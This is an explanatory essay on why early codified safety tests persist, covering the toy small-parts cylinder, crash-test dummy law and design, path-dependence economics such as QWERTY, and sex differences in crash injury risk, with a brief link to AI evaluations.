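# How early product safety tests become locked in

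## What is a codified safety test, and when is it locked in?

A codified safety test is a test procedure that a government or standards body has written into a law, regulation or formal standard, with fixed equipment, conditions and pass mark. Examples include crash tests for cars, impact tests for helmets, furnace tests for walls and animal tests for chemicals. Regulators rely on these tests because they can't wait for a product to hurt people, or hurt people deliberately, to find out whether it is safe. Each test therefore needs a substitute for the real thing, such as a driver's chest or a burning room, and the people who write the first test choose that substitute using the knowledge and equipment they have at the time.

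Researchers later found faults in many of those early choices, but regulators often kept the tests for decades afterwards. It is not obvious why. An old test may be keeping a better one out, or it may only have outlasted its usefulness. The same question now applies to AI evaluations, which governments are starting to write into law and standards. These are procedures that measure what an AI system can do, or how it behaves, to inform a safety decision.

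### One test taken apart

In the American test for choking hazards in toys, a tester puts the toy into a small cylinder. If the toy fits entirely inside, nobody may sell it for children under three. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household products, approved the test in June 1979 by three votes to one, and it took effect on January 1, 1980 (CPSC, 1979).

Whoever writes a safety test must decide how much of a hazard it will cover. CPSC had an estimate of 3,800 small-parts injuries to children under ten in three months, almost half of them to children under three, and death certificates for more than 50 children under three. It wrote a rule for children under three but exempted articles with "utilitarian, educational or other value", including crayons, modelling clay, clothing and balloons. The exemptions mattered more than the size of the test cylinder. CPSC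 later counted 146 children who choked to death on toys or other children's articles between 1980 and 1989. About 70 percent of these cases involved balloons, small balls or marbles, which the existing rules did not cover.

The surrogate is the object that stands in for a person or a real event. Here it is the cylinder, which, according to CPSC's *Small Parts Ban and Choking Hazard Labeling*, approximates the fully expanded throat of a child under three. It is 1.25 inches wide, and its slanted floor makes it between 1 and 2.25 inches deep. *Prevention of Choking Among Children* (American Academy of Pediatrics, 2010) traces these dimensions in part to Chevalier Jackson, a physician who in the early 1900s used a bronchoscope to recover objects from patients' airways. Those patients had lived long enough to reach a doctor, so the objects he collected presumably include too few of the kind that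 kill within minutes.

The test conditions specify how to use the surrogate. Under CPSC's *Size requirements and test procedure* (2012), the tester tries to fit the toy into the cylinder in any orientation, without compressing it. A toy that does not fit then goes through "use and abuse" tests that imitate rough treatment, and the tester tries each piece that has come off. CPSC left out the bite tests in that series, and it does not count loose paper, fabric, yarn, fuzz, elastic or string. The ban on compressing makes the result easy to agree on, but it also allows a soft piece slightly wider than the cylinder to pass, although a child may be able to squeeze it into a narrower space.

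The tester checks whether an object fits inside a cylinder, without accounting for its shape or whether it would seal an airway. Yet according to the American Academy of Pediatrics, round, ovoid and cylindrical objects pose the greatest risk of choking death, apart from things like balloons that mould themselves to the airway, because they can plug the airway and are hard to dislodge. A long, thin object can also pass just because it is too long to fit. *Choking Hazards* (Neofotistos, Cowles and Sharma, 2017) describes how two small children choked to death on plastic nails from a toy workbench. The nails were 3 inches long, three quarters of an inch longer than the cylinder is deep.

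The last part of the test is the pass mark. A toy fails if even one piece fits in the cylinder, with no tolerance or intermediate grades, so the result depends mostly on the cylinder's width. One group of researchers, whose work the Academy summarises, wanted a different width, 1.75 inches. Another, after examining about 7,000 injuries from 15 countries, recommended 1.75 inches for spherical objects and 1.5 inches for the rest. A wider cylinder catches more of the dangerous toys but also bans more harmless ones, a trade-off that anatomy can inform but not settle.

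### Reproducibility and validity

Reproducibility is how closely repeated runs of a test agree, within one laboratory or between laboratories. Validity is how well the result tracks the real-world harm the test is meant to predict. The cylinder is extremely reproducible, because two testers with the same gauge and the same wooden block will almost never disagree. Its validity is decent but imperfect. In a study that the American Academy of Pediatrics cites, 14 of 101 objects that had caused a choking death met the requirements for toys for children under three, so the test would have stopped most of them. The study doesn't show how many harmless toys the cylinder rejects, because the researchers looked only at objects that had caused deaths.

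A test can be almost perfectly reproducible and still measure the wrong thing. Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly (2005), in *The Process of Evaluation and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*, give a neat example. The three worked at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, which grades its dummies by the coefficient of variation:

$$CV = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the readings}}{\text{mean of the readings}} \times 100\%$$

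The agency rates a coefficient of variation of up to 5 percent as excellent and anything over 10 percent as unacceptable. If a dummy's rib hits a stop after moving 50 millimetres, repeated hard strikes will all produce a reading of 50, giving a coefficient of variation of zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three cars would push a real driver's rib in by 52, 60 and 75 millimetres, but the dummy reads 50 in all three. A buyer or regulator would treat the cars as equal. Testing the dummy at ten more laboratories would not help, because every run would have the same error, and agreement between the laboratories would only make the number look more trustworthy. Rhule and her colleagues recommend testing such a dummy at around 40 millimetres, well short of the stop, which gives a valid measure of how repeatable the rib is. Whether a human rib would have moved 40 millimetres under the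 same blow is a question of biofidelity, meaning how closely a dummy or headform's response to an impact matches a human body's.

American law has emphasized reproducibility more than the ability to predict injury. The vehicle safety act of 1966 requires standards in "objective terms", and in 1972 a federal appeals court threw out NHTSA's first dummy requirement because the specifications were too loose to give consistent results. The court did not decide whether the dummy was a poor predictor of human injury. NHTSA responded by adding Part 572 to the federal rulebook for detailed dummy specifications. Rhule and colleagues write that biofidelity, or how closely a dummy responds like a human body, is an important consideration in admitting a dummy but is "not a requirement in Part 572". The imbalance is understandable, because two laboratories can discover within a week that their results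 disagree, and a manufacturer can take the disagreement to court, whereas a weak link between test scores and injuries may take years of accident records to show.

Evaluators can assess the two properties separately. In a 1995 audit of government crash tests, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, assessed the reliability of the results separately from their relation to real injuries and deaths. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) call for AI evaluations to have both properties, with instruments that give consistent results and results that hold outside the test. They find that static benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, are weak on the second property.

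### How a test gets its force

A mandatory rule binds everyone who sells the product. Examples include the toy cylinder and the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set the minimum that any new car must meet to be sold in the United States.

A voluntary standard comes from a private body, such as ASTM International. No law compels firms to follow it, but they often do. SEMA, a trade association for makers of aftermarket car parts, warns that a company that ignores an industry standard may risk product liability claims.

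An agency can make a private standard legally binding by citing it in a rule, which is called incorporation by reference. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the agency to give the standard's title, date and edition, and limits the effect to the edition approved, excluding "future amendments or revisions". If the standards body later improves its test, the older edition stays in force until the agency amends its rule. ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, lists such updating among the issues that agencies frequently confront. Congress can also make a private standard binding, as it did in 2008 with most of the 2007 edition of ASTM's toy standard, according to CPSC.

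A consumer rating does not determine whether a product can legally be sold, so its tests can be stricter than those required by law. A New Car Assessment Programme (NCAP) crashes new cars and publishes scores in the hope that buyers will choose the better ones. Euro NCAP runs one such programme, and the US government runs a separate one, which crashes cars at higher energy than the mandatory tests do.

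In the European Union, product laws since 1985 have tended to state only "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. Once the Commission has assessed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow it have a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may prove compliance another way, but they must then make the case themselves, so most have good reason to use the standard. If the European Parliament or a member state objects to a cited standard, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The EU's AI Act also uses harmonised standards in this way.

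It also matters who runs the test, and for cars the United States relies on self-certification. Under the U.S. Code's *Certification of compliance*, the manufacturer declares that the car meets the standards and fixes a permanent label to it, but must not do so if reasonable care would have revealed that the declaration was false. NHTSA issues no approvals, though it has checked a selection of products itself since 1968. The manufacturer need not run the official test, because engineering analysis or computer simulation can be enough. In a notice that overrides a 2016 letter to Google, NHTSA confirmed that the codified procedures govern the agency's own compliance testing, and that a manufacturer need not design a car so that those procedures can be carried out on it. Still, a manufacturer that expects the government to crash its car in a particular way has good reason to crash it that way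 first.

Third-party approval requires someone other than the maker to approve a product before it is sold. In Europe, for example, a national authority approves a type of car before the manufacturer may sell it. American toys now only partly fit this model, since an outside laboratory tests children's products before sale but CPSC itself does not test them.

### Three conditions for lock-in

Lock-in is the continued use of a test with a known flaw, although a workable better one exists, because the old one is already established. A claim of lock-in therefore needs evidence of three things:

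1. Someone has documented a flaw that matters outside the laboratory: the test passes dangerous products or fails safe ones.
2. A better test exists and is workable, which means that people have built it, run it and shown that it tracks the harm more closely at a bearable cost.
3. The old test survives because it is established. A regulator with no test on the books would pick the rival.

Age is not one of the criteria for lock-in, since a test may have lasted because the hazard has not changed and the test was good from the start. Neofotistos and colleagues argue that the toy cylinder is outdated partly because children have grown taller over the past fifty years, but they infer from this that throats are wider and give no throat measurements.

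The study has better evidence that some choking hazards are too large to fit the cylinder. Among 303 products recalled for small-parts hazards between 2003 and 2014, 17.1 percent were larger than the cylinder, as were the objects in three of the four deaths. The study comes from Kids In Danger, a campaign group, and its count of "choking incidents" includes children who only mouthed a part. Still, the deaths are hard to dispute, and official records may understate the problem. US law requires firms to report when a child chokes on a small part, which the Federal Register (1995) defines as one that fits the cylinder. That duty does not cover choking on larger objects, so some of the cases the test misses are also missing from the reports.

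Proposing an alternative test is easier than showing that it would be better. A wider gauge would cost almost nothing to make, and the law already requires balls for children under three to be at least 1.75 inches across. But records of deaths and recalls include only products that went wrong, so they don't measure how many harmless toys a wider gauge would remove from shops.

The case for lock-in is weakest on the third condition, because CPSC did review the cylinder. It knew of six deaths from items that pass the test, four of them from one type of small human figure. It kept the test because, it said, the rules prevented all but a small number of the incidents they addressed, and it told its staff to look for a separate remedy for the figures. Congress has since added the rule for balls, and testing bodies have added extra templates, including one for rattles that STC's *Identify Potential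 Choking Hazards* (2021) describes, but neither has replaced the cylinder. The Toy Association, which speaks for the industry, takes the repeated reviews and the worldwide adoption of the gauge as signs that it works. Worldwide adoption is poor evidence, since countries copy one another, and Congress was hardly re-evaluating one gauge when it made most of the toy standard mandatory in 2008. CPSC's own review is better evidence. The regulator seems to have kept an old test with a known flaw mainly on its merits, rather than because the test was locked in.

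Regulators have good reasons to keep a flawed test. GAO's audit looked at trends in crash results over the years, and a new dummy or crash speed would make later results hard to compare with earlier ones. Changing a dummy also takes a lot of work. Before NHTSA adds one to its rules, engineers take several specimens apart, measure every piece, and test them in the laboratory, on sleds, and in cars. A late modification can force them to repeat earlier stages. The replacement may also be unproven. Rhule and colleagues describe a side-impact dummy, the ES-2, whose back plate carried load in a way no human back would, a defect that emerged only after extensive crash tests in several vehicles.

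An old test is not locked in if its rival is unproven, because no workable better test exists yet. But a regulator may also keep the old test because its results can be compared with earlier ones, or because of the cost of switching. The old test has these advantages only because it came first, so if they are the only reasons it survives, it is locked in, even if the regulator is right to keep it. This is an example of path dependence, in which a present choice depends on the order of earlier choices as well as on the present merits of the options. Economists disagree about how often path dependence leaves people with the worse option.

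## What makes a first test hard to replace?

The economists' argument began with typewriters. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why computer keyboards still use the QWERTY layout. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, worked it out by trial and error around 1870 to stop his machine's typebars from clashing. By the 1890s engineers had built typewriters without that problem, some with a more sensible layout. QWERTY also had little head start, since the United States had barely 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY.

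David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which typists first learned on QWERTY machines in the late 1880s. A keyboard was worth more to an office if typists knew it, and a typist's training was worth more if offices had that keyboard. David calls this technical interrelatedness. Each new QWERTY typist also made the system cheaper for everyone else to use, an economy of scale. The investment in training was hard to reverse. Because rearranging the keys was cheaper than retraining typists, manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

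Brian Arthur, another economist, put the idea into a model. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines a line of buyers who arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology gains value as more people adopt it. A buyer who prefers B will still choose A once

$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b - a}{s}$$

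where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters, $a$ and $b$ are what the two technologies would be worth to this buyer if nobody had adopted them, and $s$ is the value that each earlier adopter adds. If B is worth 8, A is worth 5 and each adopter adds 0.1, this buyer switches to A when A is more than 30 adopters ahead. From then on everybody chooses A, and its lead can only grow. The winner depends on who happened to arrive early. In the published version, Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In By Historical Events*, concludes that the outcome is not necessarily efficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily change it.

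Chance probably matters less for safety tests, because regulators choose them deliberately. But Arthur's 1983 paper also describes a case that does not fit his model, and he considers it the most common in practice. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, the users and their equipment have adapted to it. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways. Engineers had sound reasons to choose both, and many first safety tests were also sensible choices when they were made.

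### A worked example

Suppose that every firm in an industry uses the same safety test, and that a better one appears. Let $n$ be the share of firms that use the new test. With invented numbers, the value of each test to a firm that uses it is:

$$V_{\text{old}} = 5 + 6(1-n) \qquad V_{\text{new}} = 8 + 6n$$

The 5 and the 8 are the values of the tests on their own. The 6 is the value of using the same test as everyone else, which includes having many laboratories that can run it and customers who understand the results.

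| Share of firms on the new test | Value of the old test | Value of the new test | Average across all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| 25% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 8 | 11 | 9.5 |
| 75% | 6.5 | 12.5 | 11 |
| 100% | 5 | 14 | 14 |

Suppose a firm's payoff is $11 - 6n$ with the old test and $8 + 6n$ with the new one, where $n$ is the share of firms using the new test. At the start, every firm uses the old test and gets 11. A firm that switches alone gets 8, so no firm switches, even though each would get 14 if they all switched together. A firm gains by switching on its own only once more than 25 percent of firms use the new test.

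During a gradual changeover, the average firm is also worse off than before until three quarters of the industry has switched, and the first firms to switch are the first to lose. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, call the resulting reluctance to switch "excess inertia". They also describe the opposite danger, "excess momentum", which leaves users of the old standard stranded. In the example, the last firm on the old test gets only 5.

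A regulator can make everyone switch to a new test together by setting a date for the change. No one could set such a date for American typists to switch keyboards. The difficulty of switching together may therefore explain why a voluntary test survives, but it can't fully explain why a mandatory one does, because something must also stop the regulator from setting a date.

### When is an old choice a mistake?

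The best-known critics of the keyboard story are Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, like a habit of parting one's hair on the left.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. People may regret it, and changing course is costly.
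- **Third degree:** a better arrangement is feasible, or was feasible earlier, and somebody knew enough to choose it, but people did not.

Only the third degree is an error that anyone could have remedied. In the example, each firm gains 3 points if they all switch together. If switching costs each firm the equivalent of 4 points, the industry should keep its current test, even if starting with the new one would have been much better. If it costs 1 point, staying is a mistake. Both situations are lock-in, but a regulator should intervene only when the gain from switching exceeds the cost.

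Liebowitz and Margolis think markets rarely make third-degree errors, because whoever knows about the better option can usually profit from it. They compare a new technology with a new town. The first firms to arrive have few neighbours to benefit from, but a landowner can offer them cheap leases and recover the money from later arrivals. The owner of a promising technology can subsidise early users in the same way.

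They also dispute the historical examples. They call the QWERTY case "highly problematic", and they argue that the VHS video format beat Betamax because its larger cassette held more tape and so recorded for longer. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, also finds that QWERTY met its users' needs highly efficiently. David had relied on wartime US Navy experiments in which the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. These disputes make the keyboard poor evidence that lock-in is common or costly. They don't refute the logic of the model, but they do mean that lock-in has to be shown separately in each case.

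The critics' argument is weaker for safety tests than for video recorders. A public test procedure usually has no owner who could pay firms to adopt it early and recover the money later. More importantly, much of the benefit of a better test goes to people who don't choose the test. Suppose the new test's 3 extra points go to passengers instead of firms. Each firm then gets 11 whether everyone uses the old test or the new one, so even a tiny switching cost is a reason to oppose the change. Because the firms gain nothing by switching together, they will keep the old test even if they can communicate freely.

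In a later encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) report no empirical support for lock-in to inferior options in private markets, but add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, expects institutions to be path dependent too. People in an organisation rely on shared codes and channels of information, which he compares to durable equipment, and they use past experience to predict what others will do. A codified test likewise gives engineers, laboratories and regulators a common language and lets each predict what the others will accept.

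### What holds a safety test in place

Laboratories have already paid for the old test. Suppose an old impact rig costs $2,000 per test to run, while a new rig would cost $1,500 to run plus $1,000 per test to pay for the equipment. A laboratory starting from nothing might well buy the new rig, but one that owns the old rig will keep it, because $2,000 is less than $2,500. Liebowitz and Margolis treat this as an ordinary first-degree case, rightly, because throwing away working equipment is wasteful. Trained staff add to the cost of switching, as typists did. This obstacle should shrink as equipment wears out and people retire, unless the laboratory replaces them like for like.

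Old data make a first test harder to replace over time, because a series of results becomes more valuable as it gets longer. An agency that changes its crash-test dummy could keep new results comparable with old ones by testing the same car models with both dummies for a while, but this is expensive because each test destroys a car.

Manufacturers also design products around the test. A carmaker that has spent years adjusting its padding and belts to suit one dummy may do badly with another, even if its cars are no more dangerous than a competitor's. It then has a reason to defend the old test, whether or not the test is good. In the Federal Register (2026), NHTSA writes that technical requirements from the 1970s and 1980s "often ossify" and force manufacturers to design for a particular procedure instead of the safety objective behind it. NHTSA published this notice as part of a deregulation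 programme and named no ossified standards in it, so it is better evidence of the agency's current opinion than of how common the problem is.

Incorporation by reference adds a legal delay, because adopting a newer edition means amending the rule, which can take a lot of work. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), which rejected NHTSA's first dummy, the Sixth Circuit said the agency had issued 24 notices on a single standard for protecting car occupants since July 1969. One round drew comments from more than 120 parties. An agency that has finished such a rule is reluctant to reopen it for a small improvement by a standards committee, such as a better neck joint.

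Committees should make a test easier to replace. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) describes them as a way for firms to negotiate before anyone makes an irrevocable choice. In the worked example, a committee could move the whole industry from 11 to 14 in one vote. But committees that work by consensus also give weight to sustained objections, so a minority with products or equipment tied to the old test may be able to delay a change that would benefit everyone else. Membership also matters, because manufacturers and test laboratories can pay engineers to attend meetings for years, while the people who will be hurt by a bad product mostly don't know it yet.

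Product liability law gives firms another reason to stay with the recognised test. A manufacturer that has passed it can tell a jury that it followed accepted practice. If the manufacturer also runs a newer test and its product does badly, plaintiffs can use the result as evidence, so the cautious legal choice may be not to run the newer test. Passing the recognised test gives only partial protection, because American courts generally treat compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care, not as a full defence.

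The burden of proof also favours the existing test. In the 2026 notice, NHTSA asks anyone who considers a requirement obsolete to cite it and supply data or technical analysis to show why. That is reasonable, since manufacturers could otherwise call any rule they disliked obsolete. But the first test was often adopted when there was no other test to compare it with. When NHTSA proposed its first dummy specification in 1970, it admitted that the results might not be fully reproducible and defended the choice as "evidently the most complete set available at this time". A later test has to beat the existing one. In toxicology, it may even have to match the results of an animal test that does not reliably reproduce its own results.

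### Objective and practicable

For American cars, the burden of proof comes from the vehicle safety act of 1966, which requires every standard to be "practicable", to "meet the need for motor vehicle safety" and to be "stated in objective terms". The Sixth Circuit applied all three requirements in 1972, when Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers challenged a standard that would have required passive restraints in new cars by August 1975. Passive restraints, which at the time in effect meant airbags, protect people without any action on their part.

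The court rejected the manufacturers' argument that the standard was not practicable because airbag technology was not ready. Practicability covers technical ability and cost, but NHTSA may require technology that does not yet exist, as long as it does not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business. The manufacturers also argued that belts protected people better than airbags. The court found that each had advantages in different crashes and left the choice to the agency's expertise.

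It was much stricter about objectivity. A test is objective, the court held, if it can produce identical results under identical conditions, follows a rational procedure that settles the matter, and relies on instruments instead of opinions. NHTSA's dummy, which followed a specification called J963 from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), failed for three reasons:

- The neck could be very stiff, very flexible or anything in between, which changed the forces on the head.
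- The rules for the chest were so loose that two dummies could both comply and still record very different peak decelerations.
- The specification for the head left room for differences that affected the readings of the instrument inside it.

The SAE's own dummy subcommittee had warned in May 1971 that J963 described a research tool and could serve only as a guide. NHTSA made it a legal requirement by citing it in a rule. As a compromise, the agency offered not to hold a failed government test against a manufacturer if the car had passed the manufacturer's own test and NHTSA concluded that differences between the dummies had caused the failure. The court called this assurance "illusory" because it replaced a measurement with the agency's judgment.

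The judges struck out the dummy requirement and told NHTSA to delay passive restraints until a reasonable time after it had issued an objective specification. A later appeals court, in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, summarised the decision as finding that the dummies had failed to replicate several characteristics of the human body. That summary overstates the 1972 court's concern with biofidelity. The court objected that the specification allowed different necks, chests and heads, and a precisely specified dummy would have met that objection even if it was unrealistic.

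The court therefore examined reproducibility closely but gave the agency wide discretion over what safety required. Someone who thinks a dummy predicts injuries badly must persuade the agency, or convince a court that the agency's choice was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that two dummies give different results. This favours repeatable tests over more lifelike ones. A human neck bends in several directions and a human chest gives way unevenly. Every joint or soft layer that imitates them is another part that engineers must make the same way each time, so a simple, stiff dummy is easier to copy. The law allows a more lifelike dummy, but its designers must make its results repeatable before its realism can count in its favour.

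NHTSA had already noted that having the dummy's design "frozen" by detailed drawings and complete equipment specifications would satisfy the objectivity requirement. This prevents two laboratories from using different dummies, but it also means that anyone who improves the dummy must get the drawings in the rule changed.

Judge Miller, dissenting in part, thought "objective" should mean only measurable, and that the requirement applied to the safety standard, not to the instrument used to check compliance. On this reading, NHTSA could have kept its injury limits while it and the industry improved the dummy. Miller warned that the majority was indefinitely postponing a device that promised to save lives. The majority replied that a manufacturer could not be expected to develop a safety device and the instrument for testing it at the same time. The majority had the better argument on fairness,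 since a car that passed the manufacturer's own test could have failed the government's, and the manufacturer faced substantial penalties. The ruling also kept an immature dummy from becoming the established one. But every later dummy must meet the same objectivity requirement, even if it is a clear improvement.

A case decided a few months later shows what can happen when a new test fails in court. NHTSA had also planned to use the dummy to test seat belts for drivers and front passengers. In the Sixth Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), Ford argued that these belts now had no valid test and that the agency must write a new one. The court held instead that the belts must meet Standard 209, which had applied since February 1967. That standard covered the webbing's width, breaking strength, stretch, colourfastness and resistance to micro-organisms,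 but not the crash-dummy readings that NHTSA had wanted to use to judge the risk to the wearer. Because the 1967 tests were already in force, nobody had to prove that they predicted injuries better than the dummy did.

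## Why did the average man become the crash-test occupant?

The dummy that the Sixth Circuit rejected in 1972 and the one NHTSA replaced it with both represented a man of average size. Male dummies predate the agency. In 1949 the US Air Force began testing ejection seats with Sierra Sam, a dummy the size of a large man, and carmakers at first borrowed military dummies. According to *You Can’t Learn A Lot from a Dummy* (Vogel, 2026), the first dummy designed for cars was Samuel Alderson's VIP of 1968, which copied the weight distribution of an average man. In 1971 General Motors combined elements of two competing dummies into a "hybrid", and in 1976 it introduced the Hybrid III, which is still the dummy NHTSA uses most.

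The Hybrid III represents a man of about 5 feet 9 inches and 172 pounds. That was a defensible first choice. Most people killed in cars were men, as they still are, and a laboratory that can afford only one dummy will want a typical body rather than an extreme one. But a typical man is not a typical adult. Carlsson, Davidsson and Svensson (2026), in *Improvement and evaluation of the 50th percentile female prototype rear impact dummy*, put the average male dummy at roughly the 90th to 95th percentile of women, which means that at least nine women in ten are smaller. Linder and Svensson (2019), in *Road safety*, give the body sizes that dummy designers have used, from measurements published in 1983:

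| Body | Height | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Small woman (5th percentile) | 151.1 cm | 47.3 kg |
| Average woman (50th percentile) | 161.8 cm | 62.3 kg |
| Average man (50th percentile) | 175.3 cm | 77.3 kg |
| Large man (95th percentile) | 186.9 cm | 102.3 kg |

Engineers have built versions of the Hybrid III for every row except the second. Americans have grown heavier since 1983. In federal health surveys from 2015 to 2018, the average man weighed about 200 pounds and the average woman about 171. The Hybrid III therefore now weighs about as much as the average woman but is more than five inches taller.

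### How the rules fixed the dummy

Two sets of federal rules keep the dummy in use. FMVSS 208, the standard for protecting occupants in a crash, specifies the crash conditions, the limits on injury readings and which dummy to use. Part 572 sets the dummy's specifications so that repeated tests of the same car give similar results and adequately reflect the car's safety, as GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2023) explains.

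NHTSA added the Hybrid II dummy to Part 572 in 1973. It added the Hybrid II's successor, the Hybrid III, in 1986, ten years after General Motors introduced it, and made it compulsory in FMVSS 208 tests only for cars built from September 1997. Even replacing one average-male dummy with a better one took two decades. Introducing an average-female dummy would mean designing it, adding it to Part 572 and then amending FMVSS 208 to require it.

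The dummy's instruments record acceleration, force and deflection in places such as the head, neck and chest. To interpret these readings, researchers subject cadavers to impacts, note which ones cause injuries such as broken ribs, and work out what the dummy would record under the same impacts. They use the results to draw an injury risk curve, which converts a reading into a probability of injury. FMVSS 208 sets limits that a car must meet on values calculated from the readings, including a head score based on acceleration. The test can therefore reflect a male body both in how the dummy moves and in the curve used to interpret its readings.

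GAO points out that the dummies in NHTSA's tests also have no sensors in the lower legs. A footwell that would break the driver's ankles therefore does not worsen the car's injury readings. This affects both sexes, but women break their legs and ankles more often.

### A small woman scaled from a man

Designers made dummies of other sizes by scaling the average man. The small female Hybrid III, which WhichCar dates to 1988, is 4 feet 11 inches tall and weighs 108 pounds. Linder and Svensson write that this is the size of a girl of 12 or 13 on Swedish growth charts. Scaling shrinks the male dummy's dimensions and adjusts its stiffness to match, which assumes that a small woman's body behaves like a small man's. But women have weaker necks than men of the same size, by 20 to 32 percent in one study that Linder and Svensson cite, and their necks are straighter when they sit.

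NHTSA's handout *THOR 5th Percentile Female*, which promotes a more advanced successor, describes the small female Hybrid III dummy as based primarily on scaled male data. It rates the dummy's biofidelity as good for the head and poor for the neck, shoulder, thorax, abdomen and lower extremity.

Regulators added the small female dummy because of a danger from airbags, not to represent women in general. After airbags arrived in the early 1990s, they killed a disproportionate number of small women in low-speed crashes, according to *The elderly and airbags*, a Canadian study. A short driver sits close to the wheel, where an airbag can hit her while it is still inflating. A very small dummy is well suited to testing for this hazard, and FMVSS 208 now requires one in each front seat in some of its tests.

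The US government's consumer ratings use a small female dummy in every type of crash test, but only the side pole test puts one in the driver's seat, according to Vogel. That test uses a separate side-impact dummy, the SID-IIsD, which weighs 97 pounds. In the frontal test, the small female Hybrid III sits in the passenger seat beside a male dummy in the driver's seat. Most licensed American drivers are women, according to Fortune (2025). Australia's rating programme has put a small female dummy in the driver's seat in its full-width frontal test since 2018.

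One can reasonably argue that crash tests don't need a dummy of an average woman. In the 1983 figures, her height is 44 percent of the way from the small woman's to the average man's, and her weight is exactly halfway between theirs. If injury risk changes smoothly with size, a car that protects both of them should protect her too, and a third dummy would add cost but little information.

The argument depends on three doubtful assumptions. The first is that only size matters, but both existing dummies are based on a male body, so interpolating between them reveals little about female anatomy. The second is that the effects of safety equipment change gradually with size, but a head restraint might support one person's head and push another's forward. The third is that both dummies are tested in the same seat and the same crash, but the American frontal rating puts them in different seats.

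### The gap in deaths

Comparing how many men and women die in crashes says little about their bodies, because men and women drive different cars and have different crashes. One solution is to compare people who were in the same car. Researchers take cars with a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom died, and use the passenger as a measure of how severe the crash was. This is called double-pair comparison:

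$$R = \frac{D_f / P_1}{D_m / P_2}$$

Here $D_f$ is the number of female drivers killed, and $P_1$ is the number of male passengers killed in cars driven by women. $D_m$ is the number of male drivers killed, and $P_2$ is the number of male passengers killed in cars driven by men. In an invented example, if 585 female drivers and 500 of their male passengers died, while 1,000 male drivers and 1,000 of their male passengers died, $R$ would be 1.17, meaning that the woman's risk is 17 percent higher than the man's.

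Kahane, at NHTSA, applied this method to American fatal crashes between 1975 and 2010, adding a regression that adjusted for age. *Injury Vulnerability and Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Technologies* (2013) reports that women's risk of death was 17.0 percent higher than men's, give or take 1.5 points. The gap was 25 to 30 percent for adults up to about 35 and had almost disappeared among 70-year-old drivers. Kahane thought that much of the gap might come from anatomy and physiology, but that car design could widen or narrow it.

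The 17 percent figure mostly describes older cars, since 78 percent of the vehicles in Kahane's data had no airbags, but campaigners often quote it as if it described today's. Noh, Atwood and colleagues (2022), in *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts*, repeated the analysis with crashes up to 2019. They found a gap of 18.3 percent in vehicles from model years 1960 to 2009, but 6.3 percent (±5.4 points) in those from 2010 to 2020. For 2015 to 2020, the estimate was 2.9 percent (±9.8 points). Too few of these newest cars had been in fatal crashes to tell whether they have no gap or one of more than 10 percent.

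Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, used the same method on crashes from 1975 to 2020, matching people by age, seat, vehicle type, belt use and airbag deployment. They estimated that women in their twenties to forties had about a 20 percent higher risk of death than men, which is consistent with Kahane's result for younger adults. Like Kahane's result, this estimate averages over decades of older cars.

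Small female dummies entered the American tests during this period, but new side-impact tests, better airbags, and belts that tighten in a crash and then loosen slightly to protect the ribs were also introduced. Noh and her colleagues can't separate the effects of these changes. Still, the gap in deaths narrowed even though no test used a dummy of an average-sized woman, so the lack of one didn't prevent all progress.

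### The gap in injuries

Injury studies can use far more crashes, but they usually compare people in different cars. They grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, where 1 is minor, 2 moderate, 3 serious and 6 maximal, and most report an odds ratio. If $p$ is the probability of injury, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the odds ratio is women's odds divided by men's. If 10 percent of men are injured, an odds ratio of 1.46 implies that 14 percent of women are, which is a 40 percent higher risk, not 46 percent. The two percentages are nearly equal when injuries are rare.

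The most cited study, by Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall in 2011, covered belted American drivers in crashes from 1998 to 2008. Women had 47 percent higher odds than men of a serious or worse injury (95 percent confidence interval 28 to 70 percent) and 71 percent higher odds of a moderate or worse injury. Linder and Svensson report that the researchers controlled for age, body mass, body mass index, crash scenario and direction, change of speed, number of impacts and vehicle body type, but their list does not include the weight of either vehicle.

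In 2019, Forman and colleagues studied only belted front-seat occupants in frontal crashes. They found that women had 2.4 times men's odds of a moderate or worse injury, 1.7 times the odds of a serious or worse one, and 3.8 times the odds of an ankle injury. Craig, Atwood and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes*, note that this analysis controlled for a limited set of other factors.

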